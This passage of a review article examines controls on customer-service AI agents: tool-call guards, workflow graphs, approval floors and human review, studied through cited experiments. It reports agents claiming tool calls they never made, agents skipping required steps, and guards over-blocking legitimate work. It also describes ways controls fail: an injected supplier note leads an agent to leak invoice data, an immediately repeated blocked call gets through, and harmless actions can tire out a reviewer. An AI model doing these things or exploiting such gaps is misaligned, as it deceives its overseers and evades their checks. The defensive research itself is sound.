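| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.48 | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 0.44 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 0.60 | 24 | 6 |

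PolicyGuard had the best score with every agent, and most of the gain came from refusals. It made little difference on the 26 tasks that called for action, and even the best combination reliably completed only 15 of them.

Guards that block too much can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. Adding ToolGuard's code guards to Claude Sonnet 4.6 led it to pass one more refusal task but eight fewer action tasks. Sonnet alone already refused nearly everything it should, so the guards had almost no violations left to prevent but could still block many legitimate changes. In the action tasks, they blocked 79% of its attempted changes, compared with 36% for PolicyGuard. Some of those blocks were correct because the agent had skipped a required step, but it often failed to recover from them. Kang and colleagues attribute this partly to ToolGuard's fixed error messages, which led agents to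 retry blindly.

With GPT 5.4, ToolGuard made the agent more consistent, and the share of tasks that passed all four trials rose from 0.46 to 0.52. But the success rate on a single trial fell from 64% to 57.5%, so the average customer was slightly worse off.

### How much of a policy depends on the conversation

Kang and colleagues found 43 requirements in the airline policy. Code could check 14 of them from the tool call's arguments alone, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. For example, the agent must ask for the customer's reason before cancelling a booking, and it must list the details and get a "yes" before making any change.

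The two-thirds figure somewhat overstates the need for a model. Kang and colleagues label 10 of the 29 requirements as needing only a lookup, such as whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, and a code guard can do that by querying the database. The other 19, or 44% of all the requirements, involve the conversation.

Kang and colleagues tested how much the conversation mattered by removing it from the checker's input and leaving the tool calls and their results. They used a simpler version of PolicyGuard that had no checklist, running on GPT 5.4. The agent succeeded in 26% of 104 runs on action tasks when the checker had the conversation, and in none when it didn't. Removing the conversation slightly improved refusals, from 96% to 99% of runs, as one would expect from a checker that treats every missing confirmation as a violation. A test made up only of forbidden requests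 would therefore have ranked the version without the conversation higher.

Kang and colleagues write that ToolGuard's guards receive no conversation history, but Zwerdling and colleagues list the history among the inputs a guard may use, so the version tested may have been weaker than the design allows. Yu and colleagues built a gate in ordinary code that accepts facts, including confirmations, from the customer's messages as well as from tool results, and it raised success on airline tasks. ToolGuard's poor scores are therefore good evidence against code guards that lack information their rules need, but weaker evidence against code guards in general.

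### How certain the differences are

The test has only fifty tasks, so each task moves the score by two points, and PolicyGuard's six-point gain with Sonnet 4.6 comes from three tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 95% interval on the 12-point gain runs from 0 to 26 points. With GPT 5.4, the interval on PolicyGuard's lead over ToolGuard runs from −4 to +16 points, so that comparison alone doesn't show which is better.

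Combining the results for the three agents gives stronger evidence. Compared with the prompt alone, PolicyGuard turned 20 failed tasks into passes and 5 passes into failures. These counts were 13 and 0 for refusals, and 7 and 5 for action tasks. The difference for action tasks could easily be due to chance.

The benefit was also much smaller outside the airline tasks. With PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4 completed one more task out of 114 in retail and one more out of 114 in telecom, where pass^4 rose only from 0.19 to 0.20. A company's own result will probably depend heavily on which mistakes its agent makes.

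### Model guards and code guards compared

A model guard can read paraphrases and recognise an unusual form of consent, but it is still a soft check and can be wrong. Kang and colleagues found that the checker on Gemini blocked a valid change after the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because this was not the literal word "yes". The checker also accepted the agent's unsupported claim that a particular flight existed, but the simulated booking system, a hard check, rejected the call.

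Misleading claims also made the checker less reliable. When messages from simulated customers or tool results included false statements about earlier approvals or checks, PolicyGuard's score on the refusal tasks fell from 24 to between 21 and 23, still above the 16 to 18 that the agent scored alone. Such statements would not have changed a spending limit set on a payment key.

The order of the rules can also change a model guard's verdict, although it should be irrelevant. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave four small models a list of rules and asked whether a text broke any of them, then repeated the question with the rules in a different order. Depending on the model, between 11% and 34% of verdicts changed. The accuracy of DynaGuard, a model trained specifically to apply custom rules, fell by 7.4 percentage points.

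In a second test, Li and colleagues took texts that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the list, which made the texts acceptable. DynaGuard's output changed to "safe" in only 36% of cases, compared with 82% for a general model with step-by-step reasoning. DynaGuard apparently classified many texts by whether they seemed harmful, not by the rules it had been given. In a shop, such a guard might still block a $600 refund after the manager had raised the limit from $500 to $800.

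These were models of 3 to 8 billion parameters judging text, whereas PolicyGuard used much larger models to judge tool calls, so Li and colleagues' rates probably don't carry over. A company can still run their two tests with little effort by shuffling its rules and rerunning its test cases, then deleting one rule at a time and checking whether the right verdicts change.

Code guards have neither problem, and they run much faster. PolicyGuard added 13 to 45 seconds per task, depending on the model, while Yu and colleagues' gate takes microseconds per decision. With GPT 5.4, a smaller checking model removed most of PolicyGuard's delay, but pass^4 fell to 0.52, the same as ToolGuard's. *AgentPolicyForge* trains a model guard, but notes that a company with complete code checks can use them directly.

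If the shop uses both a model guard and a code check, the guard should be able to block a payment but never to override a block by the code. Then a misreading by the guard can delay a refund, but it can't release one above the ceiling.

### Keeping over-blocking down

How well an agent recovers from a blocked call depends partly on what the refusal contains. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) checked every call by five small models against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. When the refusal included the broken rule and a hint, task success didn't differ significantly from that of the unguarded agents, and four of the five models did better than with a bare refusal.

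LEANGUARD can also search for a similar call that the policy allows and substitute it. This would save time when a call has a wrong date format, but substitutions involving money need more care, or they will produce unrequested partial refunds like those in the test by Stettler and colleagues.

An organization can also check whether a new limit blocks too much before turning it on. Yu and colleagues replay their rules over recorded conversations and count how often each rule would have refused a tool call in a run that ended correctly. One rule was based on a telecom policy's instruction to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request", but it banned payment requests when a bill was overdue, the only time they should be sent. It would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition on the tool that reactivates a phone line would have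 refused none of 44 calls, so only the payment rule needed repair.

The shop could run the same check on last month's refunds. A recording doesn't show how the agent would have responded to a refusal, so a high count of refusals is only a reason to read those cases. Someone who knows the refund policy has to decide whether the rule or the old refund was wrong.

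## Fixing the order of steps: scripted workflows around a model

A guard on tool calls can check only the calls the agent proposes. If the agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way but never requests the payment, the guard has nothing to block. The guard also can't make the agent explain the refund terms before asking for consent, and can at best block the payment afterwards.

*PolicyGuide*, an August 2026 paper by the PolicyGuard researchers, states this limit formally. Let D be the set of points at which an agent could first depart from a procedure, and C the points in D at which a checker runs before the agent acts. Even a checker that makes no errors and whose refusals are final can guarantee that the agent follows the procedure only if C = D. For example, a checker that runs only before payments misses departures at any other step.

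In phone support, a guard that checks tool calls can miss nearly all the steps. The agent talks the customer through changing settings on the customer's own phone, so it may never make a tool call for the guard to check.

Software can control the order of an agent's steps with a workflow graph, whose nodes are the steps and whose edges are the permitted moves between them. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the graph as a fixed structure around sub-agents whose output varies. Without such a graph, an agent may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition.

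### The refund as a graph

The shop's refund process has seven steps:

| Step | The model's part | The software's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identify the customer | Asks the customer to log in | Checks the login |
| 2. Look up the order | Works out which purchase the customer means | Fetches the customer's orders and has the customer pick if several fit |
| 3. Check eligibility | Asks for anything missing, such as a photograph | Applies the refund rules and chooses the next step |
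| 4. State the terms | Words the message | Fills in the amount and the card, and records that the message went out |
| 5. Obtain consent | Answers questions | Waits until the customer clicks "accept" |
| 6. Pay | None | Gets a supervisor's approval above $500, then pays |
| 7. Confirm | Words the message | Reads the payment record and fills in the result |

Step 3 has several possible outcomes. A valid claim goes on to step 4, a claim with a missing photograph goes back to the customer, a late request goes to an employee, and a claim for an order that the shop has already refunded in full is refused. If the customer declines the terms at step 5, the case closes without a payment or goes to a person.

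Most of these exits depend on records, so software can select them. If a model judges whether the photograph shows damage, the order of the steps is still a hard control, but the branch that depends on that judgment is a soft one.

### Full scripts, free steps and free agents

The shop could use this graph in three ways. In a full script, code runs every step and calls the model only to read the customer's messages and word the replies. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that looping, branching and sequencing are correct only if they happen exactly as specified, which a model that samples its output can't guarantee. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which deals with customs codes, argues that when the stages of a task are stable and known in advance, fixing them gives less variable results, easier debugging and tighter control of costs.

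*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) tested a full script on travel planning, where a plan has to satisfy many constraints at once. The scripted system had 11 constraint violations, compared with 275 for the comparison system, but only 36% of the scripted system's plans passed every test. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are better at open-ended tasks.

In a graph with free steps, the model can converse and look things up freely within a step, but only software can move the case to the next one. This suits refunds because customers give information out of order and ask about the warranty halfway through. The model can still make mistakes within a step, so each step needs an exit condition that code can check.

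The shop could also let its agent use all its tools freely and have a separate program compare the agent's progress with the graph. The program tells the agent which step is missing. A company can add such a program without rebuilding its existing agent, and this approach works well when customers raise several requests at once. But the control is soft if the program relies on a model to judge progress. PolicyGuide is a system of this kind.

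### How PolicyGuide works

PolicyGuide prepares each policy once by turning it into a graph. GPT 5.4 reads the policy and the list of tools, identifies the types of request and the procedures they share, and writes a small graph for each type. The system joins these into one graph. Ordinary code then checks, for example, that every step is reachable and that every tool that changes a record has a step that authorises it. The researchers compared the finished graphs with the policies but did not edit the graphs. The airline graph has 158 nodes, the retail graph 104 and the telecom graph 127.

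During a conversation, the checker, a second copy of the agent's model, runs before the agent answers each customer message:

1. It lists the customer's open requests, merges duplicates and drops any that the customer has abandoned.
2. For each request, it starts from the saved position in the graph and tests whether the conversation meets the condition at that node. Facts about eligibility count only if a tool result confirms them, but consent can come from the customer's own words.
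3. It moves forward until it reaches a condition that isn't met, and the agent receives an instruction for that step.
4. Code saves the position and status of each request, the records it concerns, and which record-changing tools are now open.

If the agent tries to change a record before the graph allows it, software removes the call and runs the checker again, but only once per customer message. When the researchers forced the agent to repeat a blocked call immediately, the call went through in all 13 cases. PolicyGuide therefore advises the agent more than it restrains it, so a shop using it would still need hard limits in the payment tool.

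### Why the gain differed so much

The main test used GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker on the τ²-bench customer-service tasks. Mean pass^4, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four trials, rose from 0.42 to 0.62 across the three domains, but the gains were very uneven:

| Domain | Rules that fix an order | pass^4 without PolicyGuide | pass^4 with PolicyGuide | 95% interval for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
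| Airline | 2 of 43 | 0.46 | 0.62 | +0.02 to +0.30 |
| Retail | 1 of 28 | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.07 to +0.11 |
| Telecom | 27 of 50 | 0.19 | 0.61 | +0.32 to +0.53 |

The second column explains much of the difference. A rule fixes the order of steps if the agent must wait for the outcome of one step before it takes another. For an overdue phone bill, the agent sends a payment request, takes the payment only after the customer accepts, and checks that the bill shows as paid before telling the customer so. The retail rules are mostly conditions that must hold when the agent changes a customer's order, such as the order's status and the customer's consent. The agent can establish these in any sequence, and a guard at the tool call can check them all, so a graph adds little.

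The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, on a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks. The agent alone scored 0.25. With the graph in its prompt but no checker, it scored 0.33. With a checker that had the ordinary policy text instead of the graph, it scored 0.35, and with both the checker and the graph, it scored 0.68. In retail, putting the graph in the agent's prompt lowered its score from 0.58 to 0.35. A company that adds a graph to the prompt without a checker should not expect the gain that the full system made in telecom.

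Some other agents may gain much less from a checker because they rarely fail. GPT 5.4 without help completed 38% of the telecom tasks on a single trial, while Claude Opus 4.6 completes nearly all of them, according to LLM Stats, though the set-ups may differ.

Other models were tested with the same graph only on the airline tasks. PolicyGuide raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass^4 from 0.48 to 0.68. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.72 to 0.78, which was no better than with PolicyGuard. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuide reliably completed 9 of the 26 airline tasks that called for an action, compared with 5 for PolicyGuard. But it reliably completed only 22 of the 24 that called for a refusal, while PolicyGuard completed all 24.

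Agents could reach the right result without following the correct procedure. Of 160 telecom runs with PolicyGuide, 142 had the right outcome, but only 90 of these also passed every check on the order of steps, so more than a third of the successful runs broke a procedural rule. The unguided agent had 79 right outcomes, 28 of them with the right procedure.

The checker adds $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each conversation. It also makes conversations take about five and a half times as long. The average simulated task took more than three minutes with the checker, compared with 35 to 46 seconds without it. The extra cost and time may be acceptable for a $620 refund but are hard to justify for a question about opening hours.

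### Scripts and free agents compared

Some studies have compared scripted and free designs on the same work. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) automated a Brazilian breast specialist's task of downloading mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website. One version was an ordinary script with no language model. The other was an agent running on a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that decided for itself where to click. Both versions downloaded reports for the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

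| | Script | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions to download or skip | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Reports missed | 0 of 142 | 5 of 142 |
| Wrong or duplicate downloads | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The team traced the script's wrong downloads to a fault in how the script selected part of the page, and fixed the fault. But they couldn't explain why the agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second. The website's layout didn't change during the test, so the agent's main potential advantage, coping with a redesigned page, wasn't tested.

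The evidence conflicts for customer conversations, which are less predictable than a website. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra et al., 2026) compared two agents on 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. One agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. The other received one step at a time, and code chose the next step based on the results of tool calls. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, its score was the share of correct inputs. With GPT-4o, the single-prompt agent averaged 0.56 and the step-by-step agent averaged 0.72.

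All of that gain came from cases where something went wrong. When every tool worked and the customer supplied all the details, both versions scored 0.87. When a tool failed, the single-prompt agent scored 0.51 and the step-by-step agent scored 0.86, because the single-prompt agent often continued anyway. When the customer left out a required detail, the single-prompt agent scored 0.31 and the step-by-step agent scored 0.53. The team works for Observe.AI, which sells step-by-step agents, and tested models from 2024.

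Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 procedures for travel booking, technical support and insurance claims, either in full in the prompt or one step at a time through LangGraph, a popular tool for building workflow graphs. Each design handled 200 simulated conversations per procedure, and a model judged the conversations.

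| Procedure | Failures with the whole procedure in the prompt | Failures with the graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% |
| Technical support | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% |

GPT-4.1, a second judge from another developer, also preferred the single prompt in 11 of 15 comparisons and never significantly preferred the graph. The graph did worse partly because the model saw only the instructions for the current step. In one travel conversation, it asked the same question three times. But the single prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation because every call included the whole procedure.

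The two studies tested different things under similar names. Code chose each branch in Balaji and colleagues' version, but in Dennis and colleagues' graph another call to the model did, so the path still depended on the model's judgment. If the model misclassified an insurance claim at the start, every later question was wrong. Dennis and colleagues also gave their agents no tools, so their test could not count wrong payments. They acknowledge that a graph may still be useful when an agent works with outside systems.

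For the shop, this favours letting code choose the branch whenever a record can settle it. Neither study combined code-chosen branches with a prompt that shows the model the whole procedure. The combination might avoid the repeated questions, but PolicyGuide's retail result is a reason to test it first.

Strong free agents can follow many procedures well. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that deal with patients, the leading GPT and Claude models passed 97% to 98% of the workflow checks. They failed mainly by acting before the patient had confirmed and by not verifying the results of tool calls. Some weaker agents claimed to have completed calls they had never made. Steps 5 and 7 of the refund graph address these faults by having code wait for the click and read the payment record.

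A fixed order does not make the judgement inside a step consistent. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, repeated simulated compliance cases at IBM and found that in some, the decision changed although the sequence of tools did not. By contrast, Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested agents on two simple tasks, calculating credit losses and sorting contract clauses, and they gave correct results in at least 97% of runs with or without a fixed order. With a fixed order, exact repetition of the full record became more common in one of four tests and less common in two, but only because the agents worded their plans differently. A compliance team should decide which differences matter before it asks for reproducible runs.

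Support agents often fail even when they call every required tool. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, gave free agents written workflows based on real calls to customers of the phone-software company Dialpad. GPT-5.4 passed 91% of the 500 cases when code checked mainly that it had called every required tool. When five model judges also assessed whether it had followed the workflow and whether it had invented any actions, its average pass rate was 45%. The judges disagreed widely, with pass rates from 34% to 59%, but even the most lenient failed far more conversations than the code did.

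### Salesforce's change of design

According to Salesforce's guide, in earlier versions of its agent product, Agentforce, the model made every decision as it went, so no sequence of steps was guaranteed. In the replacement, generally available since February 2026, developers write agents in Agent Script, a language that separates coded logic from prompt instructions. Coded logic sets variables, tests conditions and runs actions without a model. Prompt instructions are ordinary text, and the software calls the model only where they appear. Salesforce advises developers to write in code anything they can express as a condition, because "always run this check" in a prompt is only a suggestion.

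Code enforces a rule only if it runs, so its placement matters. Agent Script has one block of code that runs before the model and another that runs after it. The block before the model runs again after every tool result, so a payment placed there could go out several times. The block after the model doesn't run if an action is set to show its result directly to the customer, so a shop that put its fraud check there could lose the check by changing a display setting. The model may also repeat an action for as long as it remains available, so code has to disable the refund tool after it pays a refund.

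Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at Salesforce, rank their company's Agent Script as the highest of six levels of control and promise "absolute precision". This vendor's claim can hold only for the coded parts, and only if developers have put them in the right place.

In December 2025, Holmes and McLaughlin's *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* presented the change as a loss of confidence. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president of product marketing. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. The company also had trouble with agents that lost track of their task when customers asked distracting questions.

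A Salesforce spokesperson denied any retreat and said the company was only being more intentional about where it used the models. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company had held from the start that a model alone was not sufficient, and that it used models for conversation and code for execution. He said that "in industries like financial services or healthcare, 90% consistency is not okay."

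The dates partly support the company. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) described Agent Script in October as a way to get "more determinism and more control", so it was not a reaction to the December story. But Salesforce's criticism of its earlier design matches Parulekar's complaint quite closely. The company seems to have planned the combination because its first approach was not reliable enough, so both accounts are partly right. Neither side published failure rates for the old and new designs, so the episode is better evidence of what large customers demand than of how well Agent Script works.

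### Upkeep, dead ends and unforeseen requests

Every fixed step needs maintenance. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, someone has to change the graph as well as the prompt, and test every path that uses the date. Salesforce warns that too much fixed logic makes an agent expensive to maintain and unable to handle normal conversations. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes hand-written dialogue flows as expensive to build and maintain, and screen-clicking scripts as brittle. Its alternative learns from how support staff handle cases and passes a case back to them when its confidence is low. In a live test with about 15,000 customers in each group, staff spent 39% less active time on cases, with no loss of support quality. But a learned procedure is harder to show to an auditor than a graph.

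A graph can end a case too early or leave it stuck. Of PolicyGuide's 18 failed telecom runs, ten ended with a transfer to a person although the policy allowed a repair. In the other eight, the agent said a transfer was necessary but never made it. Every step in the refund graph therefore needs an exit that software carries out itself, including when the customer stops replying or a database is offline.

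Some requests won't fit any scripted path. *RadAgents* (2025), a system for interpreting chest X-rays, found no matching workflow for 10.4% of the questions in one test set, but for only 2.1% of the cases in a more routine report-writing task. It handed these to an agent that could choose its own steps. A shop could do the same for questions, provided that this agent has no payment tool, since otherwise the unusual cases would get the weakest controls.

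Unusual refunds, such as a claim from the family of a customer who has died, should go to an employee. If 10% of the shop's 5,000 weekly refund conversations matched no branch of the graph, staff would receive 500 extra cases a week. The shop could then read a sample of these cases and add a branch for the most common kind.

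## Human approval: when to stop, what to show and how reviewers fail

Code can hold a $620 refund until a supervisor clicks "approve", but it can't make the supervisor read the case. Companies still rely heavily on approval. Wang, Li and Tian (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person to approve actions while the agent runs. They argue that people remain indispensable because the prompt always leaves out some of what a user wants. They also think approval currently works badly because a single coding task can produce dozens of requests.

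### Who decides that a case needs approval

The simplest arrangement lets the agent ask for help when it judges a case risky. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested this on setting up new staff at a contact-centre company. Each new employee needs accounts, permissions and software, and a model had to choose one of three levels of control: standard, enhanced or human approval. Company policy requires human approval for anyone who has high data access and is also a manager or a contractor. The company supplied 166 synthetic profiles modelled on its real process, and 43 met that condition.

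| Model | Required approvals requested, model alone | Needless approvals, model alone | Required approvals, with a policy minimum | Needless approvals, with a policy minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 0 of 43 | 0 | 43 of 43 | 0 |
| llama3.1 | 43 of 43 | 10 | 43 of 43 | 8 |

Qwen2.5's output was "enhanced" for all 43 sensitive profiles, which is one level below the level that involves a person. Its stated reasons did mention the elevated risk. Its overall accuracy was still 74%, because the other 123 profiles needed no approval and it flagged none of them for approval. A company that tracked only accuracy could have missed the problem until an audit.

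However, neither model had the policy in its prompt. Qwen2.5 missed a threshold it hadn't been given, so the test doesn't show what a model would do with the rule in its prompt. Pacella and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't rely on prompts for such decisions, which may be right, but this experiment doesn't establish it. The experiment does show that a model's general assessment of risk is a poor substitute for the company's threshold, and that two models of similar size can err in opposite directions.

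Their remedy is a floor, a minimum level that code works out from the case's data fields. Let m be the level the model proposes and f the level the policy requires. The system then carries out

executed level = max(m, f),

where "max" means the stricter of the two. For a contractor with high data access, f is human approval. If the model proposes "enhanced", the system still holds the sensitive accounts until a person signs. If the model's output is unusable, code applies the policy's own level, and if several rules cover a case, the strictest one sets the floor.

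With the floor, Qwen2.5's recall (the share of required approvals that the system requested) rose from 0 to 1. Pacella and colleagues acknowledge that this was bound to happen, because the floor and the answer key come from the same policy. The guarantee assumes that the data fields and the policy are correct. It doesn't cover prompt injection in free text, mistakes in extracting data from documents, or misuse of tools later in the process. The evidence comes from one process at one company and two small models.

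In one run with the floor on, code raised Qwen2.5's choice in 143 of the 166 cases, so the model contributed very little. Pacella and colleagues concede that an ordinary rule could have made this decision alone. A model is more useful above the floor, where it can request approval for a case that no rule anticipated. The shop's code would send every refund above $500 to a supervisor, and the agent could also send a $200 claim whose photograph seems to come from a catalogue.

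The floor never lowers a level, so it doesn't prevent unnecessary approval requests, which take up a reviewer's time and attention. With llama3.1, 8 of the 51 approval requests were unnecessary.

### When a permitted action completes a forbidden sequence

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable, so a careful reviewer who sees only this request will probably approve it. Sending the file breaks the user's restriction because its contents were copied from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

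The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Similarly, a supervisor who sees only "refund $310 to the original card" can't tell that another $310 went out yesterday.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A separate program records every tool call and tracks which sources each file came from, without relying on the agent's account. The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, then the exact tool, file and recipient. A statement above the buttons gives the combined effect: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind that statement. The reviewer still has to judge the action, because the screen doesn't label it a violation.

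A study of 80 people compared four screens, with 20 people assigned to each. Every participant made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on requests that broke the user's restriction, for 960 decisions in total. The last column multiplies the median decision time by 500, for a company with 500 approvals a month.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Hours for 500 approvals |
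| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 2.3 |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 3.3 |
| The user's restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 5.4 |
| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 4.6 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger only rearranged facts that were already in the log, and the further drop in unsafe approvals, from 32.5% to 24.2%, may be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated drop was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. There is slightly better evidence that the ledger saved time, about five seconds per decision.

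The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A supervisor who sees one bad refund a month may be less alert than someone who sees one every minute. The ledger was also no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen, perhaps because one statement can't convey a long chain.

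Any summary can also make reviewers too trusting. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also raised their false confidence. They therefore want the screen to link every statement to its evidence and mark every gap in the evidence. They have not yet tested whether reviewers notice when a summary is wrong.

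For the $620 refund, a good screen would show the approval rule and the entries in the shop's evidence ledger. It could then state the effect: "This payment brings refunds on order 1058 to $620, the full price." The agent's argument for the refund can go lower down, labeled as the agent's. The approval should apply only to that exact payment, which makes the approval harder to reuse or to use when it is out of date.

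### Let code decide what it can

Even with the ledger, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues also used the program behind the screen as an automatic gate, with no reviewer. It blocked actions that broke the user's restriction or had an incomplete record.

In 120 runs with malicious content, an agent on a small Llama model carried out a forbidden action in 52 runs without the gate and in 6 with it. For an agent on a small Qwen model, the count fell from 58 to 7. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks. The study with volunteers used different cases, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a reviewer shouldn't be the main defence against anything code can detect.

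The gate depends on a complete record. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record, it detected only 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, and the agent completed 77% of legitimate tasks. They suggest sending cases with incomplete evidence to a person instead of blocking them. Reviewing those cases is a better use of a person's time than adding up earlier refunds.

### The cost in hours and in attention

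At the measured times, 500 approvals a month would take between 2.3 and 5.4 hours, which most companies could manage. The actual time would be longer, because these figures use medians, which understate the effect of a few slow cases, and leave out the time a supervisor needs to return to interrupted work. A real refund may also need a telephone call. At five minutes each, 500 approvals would take about 42 hours.

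Attention may run out before time does. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A language model scored each action for risk, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at the nth review is

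r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. A reviewer with C = 25 is perfect for the first 25 requests, catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and catches 20% from the 65th on.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to review |
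| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In a simulation, safety peaked when the reviewer saw only some of the agent's actions. Sending too few for review let dangerous ones through unseen, while sending too many tired the reviewer. The simulation did not test human reviewers, and Turan points out that the peak follows directly from the assumption that people tire in this way.

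The formula also leaves out recovery after a break and assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved at least 24% of unsafe requests in sessions of only 12 decisions. A company shouldn't copy the 64% or the 72%. The useful part of the argument is that routine requests, even those that take only a few seconds each, use up attention that a reviewer may need later for a dangerous one.

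An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation of this attack, if the system sends 88% of harmless actions for review, a reviewer with C = 25 approves the malicious one 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If it sends only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. In a shop, a fraudster could submit dozens of small, honest-looking claims before a large false one, so a limit on open claims per customer would also protect the supervisor's attention.

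Reviewers also need written criteria. Turan had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one judged 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers may differ more or less than these simulated ones, but with an instruction like "approve if it looks all right", the outcome depends on who is on duty.

### Approving without looking

Coding agents provide real cases of what happens when people face too many approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents that misused files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, such as deleted documents or leaked passwords. The rest describe demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses that could lead to harm.

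The way users reviewed actions was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people who read a request, refused it and lost nothing had little reason to write about it. Review also wasn't the most common cause, since the model contributed to 168 reports and the software around it to 218. Still, the 80 cases of switched-off approval are good evidence that people can turn off a control because it is too annoying to use. A company can stop individual employees from turning approval off, but they can still click "approve" without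 reading the request.

Zhong and colleagues built an alternative, YoloFS, that replaces most approval requests with a review at the end. The agent works on a protected view of the files, which keeps its changes separate from the originals. When it finishes, the user sees which files it added, changed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. The user must still approve access before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a leak.

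In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the harmful changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without the system, but users had fewer requests to answer with it.

The shop could adapt this by holding refunds between $200 and $500 until the evening, when a supervisor reviews one list with totals for each customer. The supervisor would see three claims from the same address together instead of hours apart. Customers would wait a few hours longer for their money. The method doesn't suit an email to a customer or a court filing at the deadline, because those take effect as soon as they go out. A tired supervisor can also skim a list as easily as a single request.

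### Physicians who oversee a diagnostic system

In medicine, the reviewer is a licensed professional who takes responsibility for the decision. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement at Google in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their system, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but must not give individual medical advice. It writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads the transcript and the note, edits the note, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

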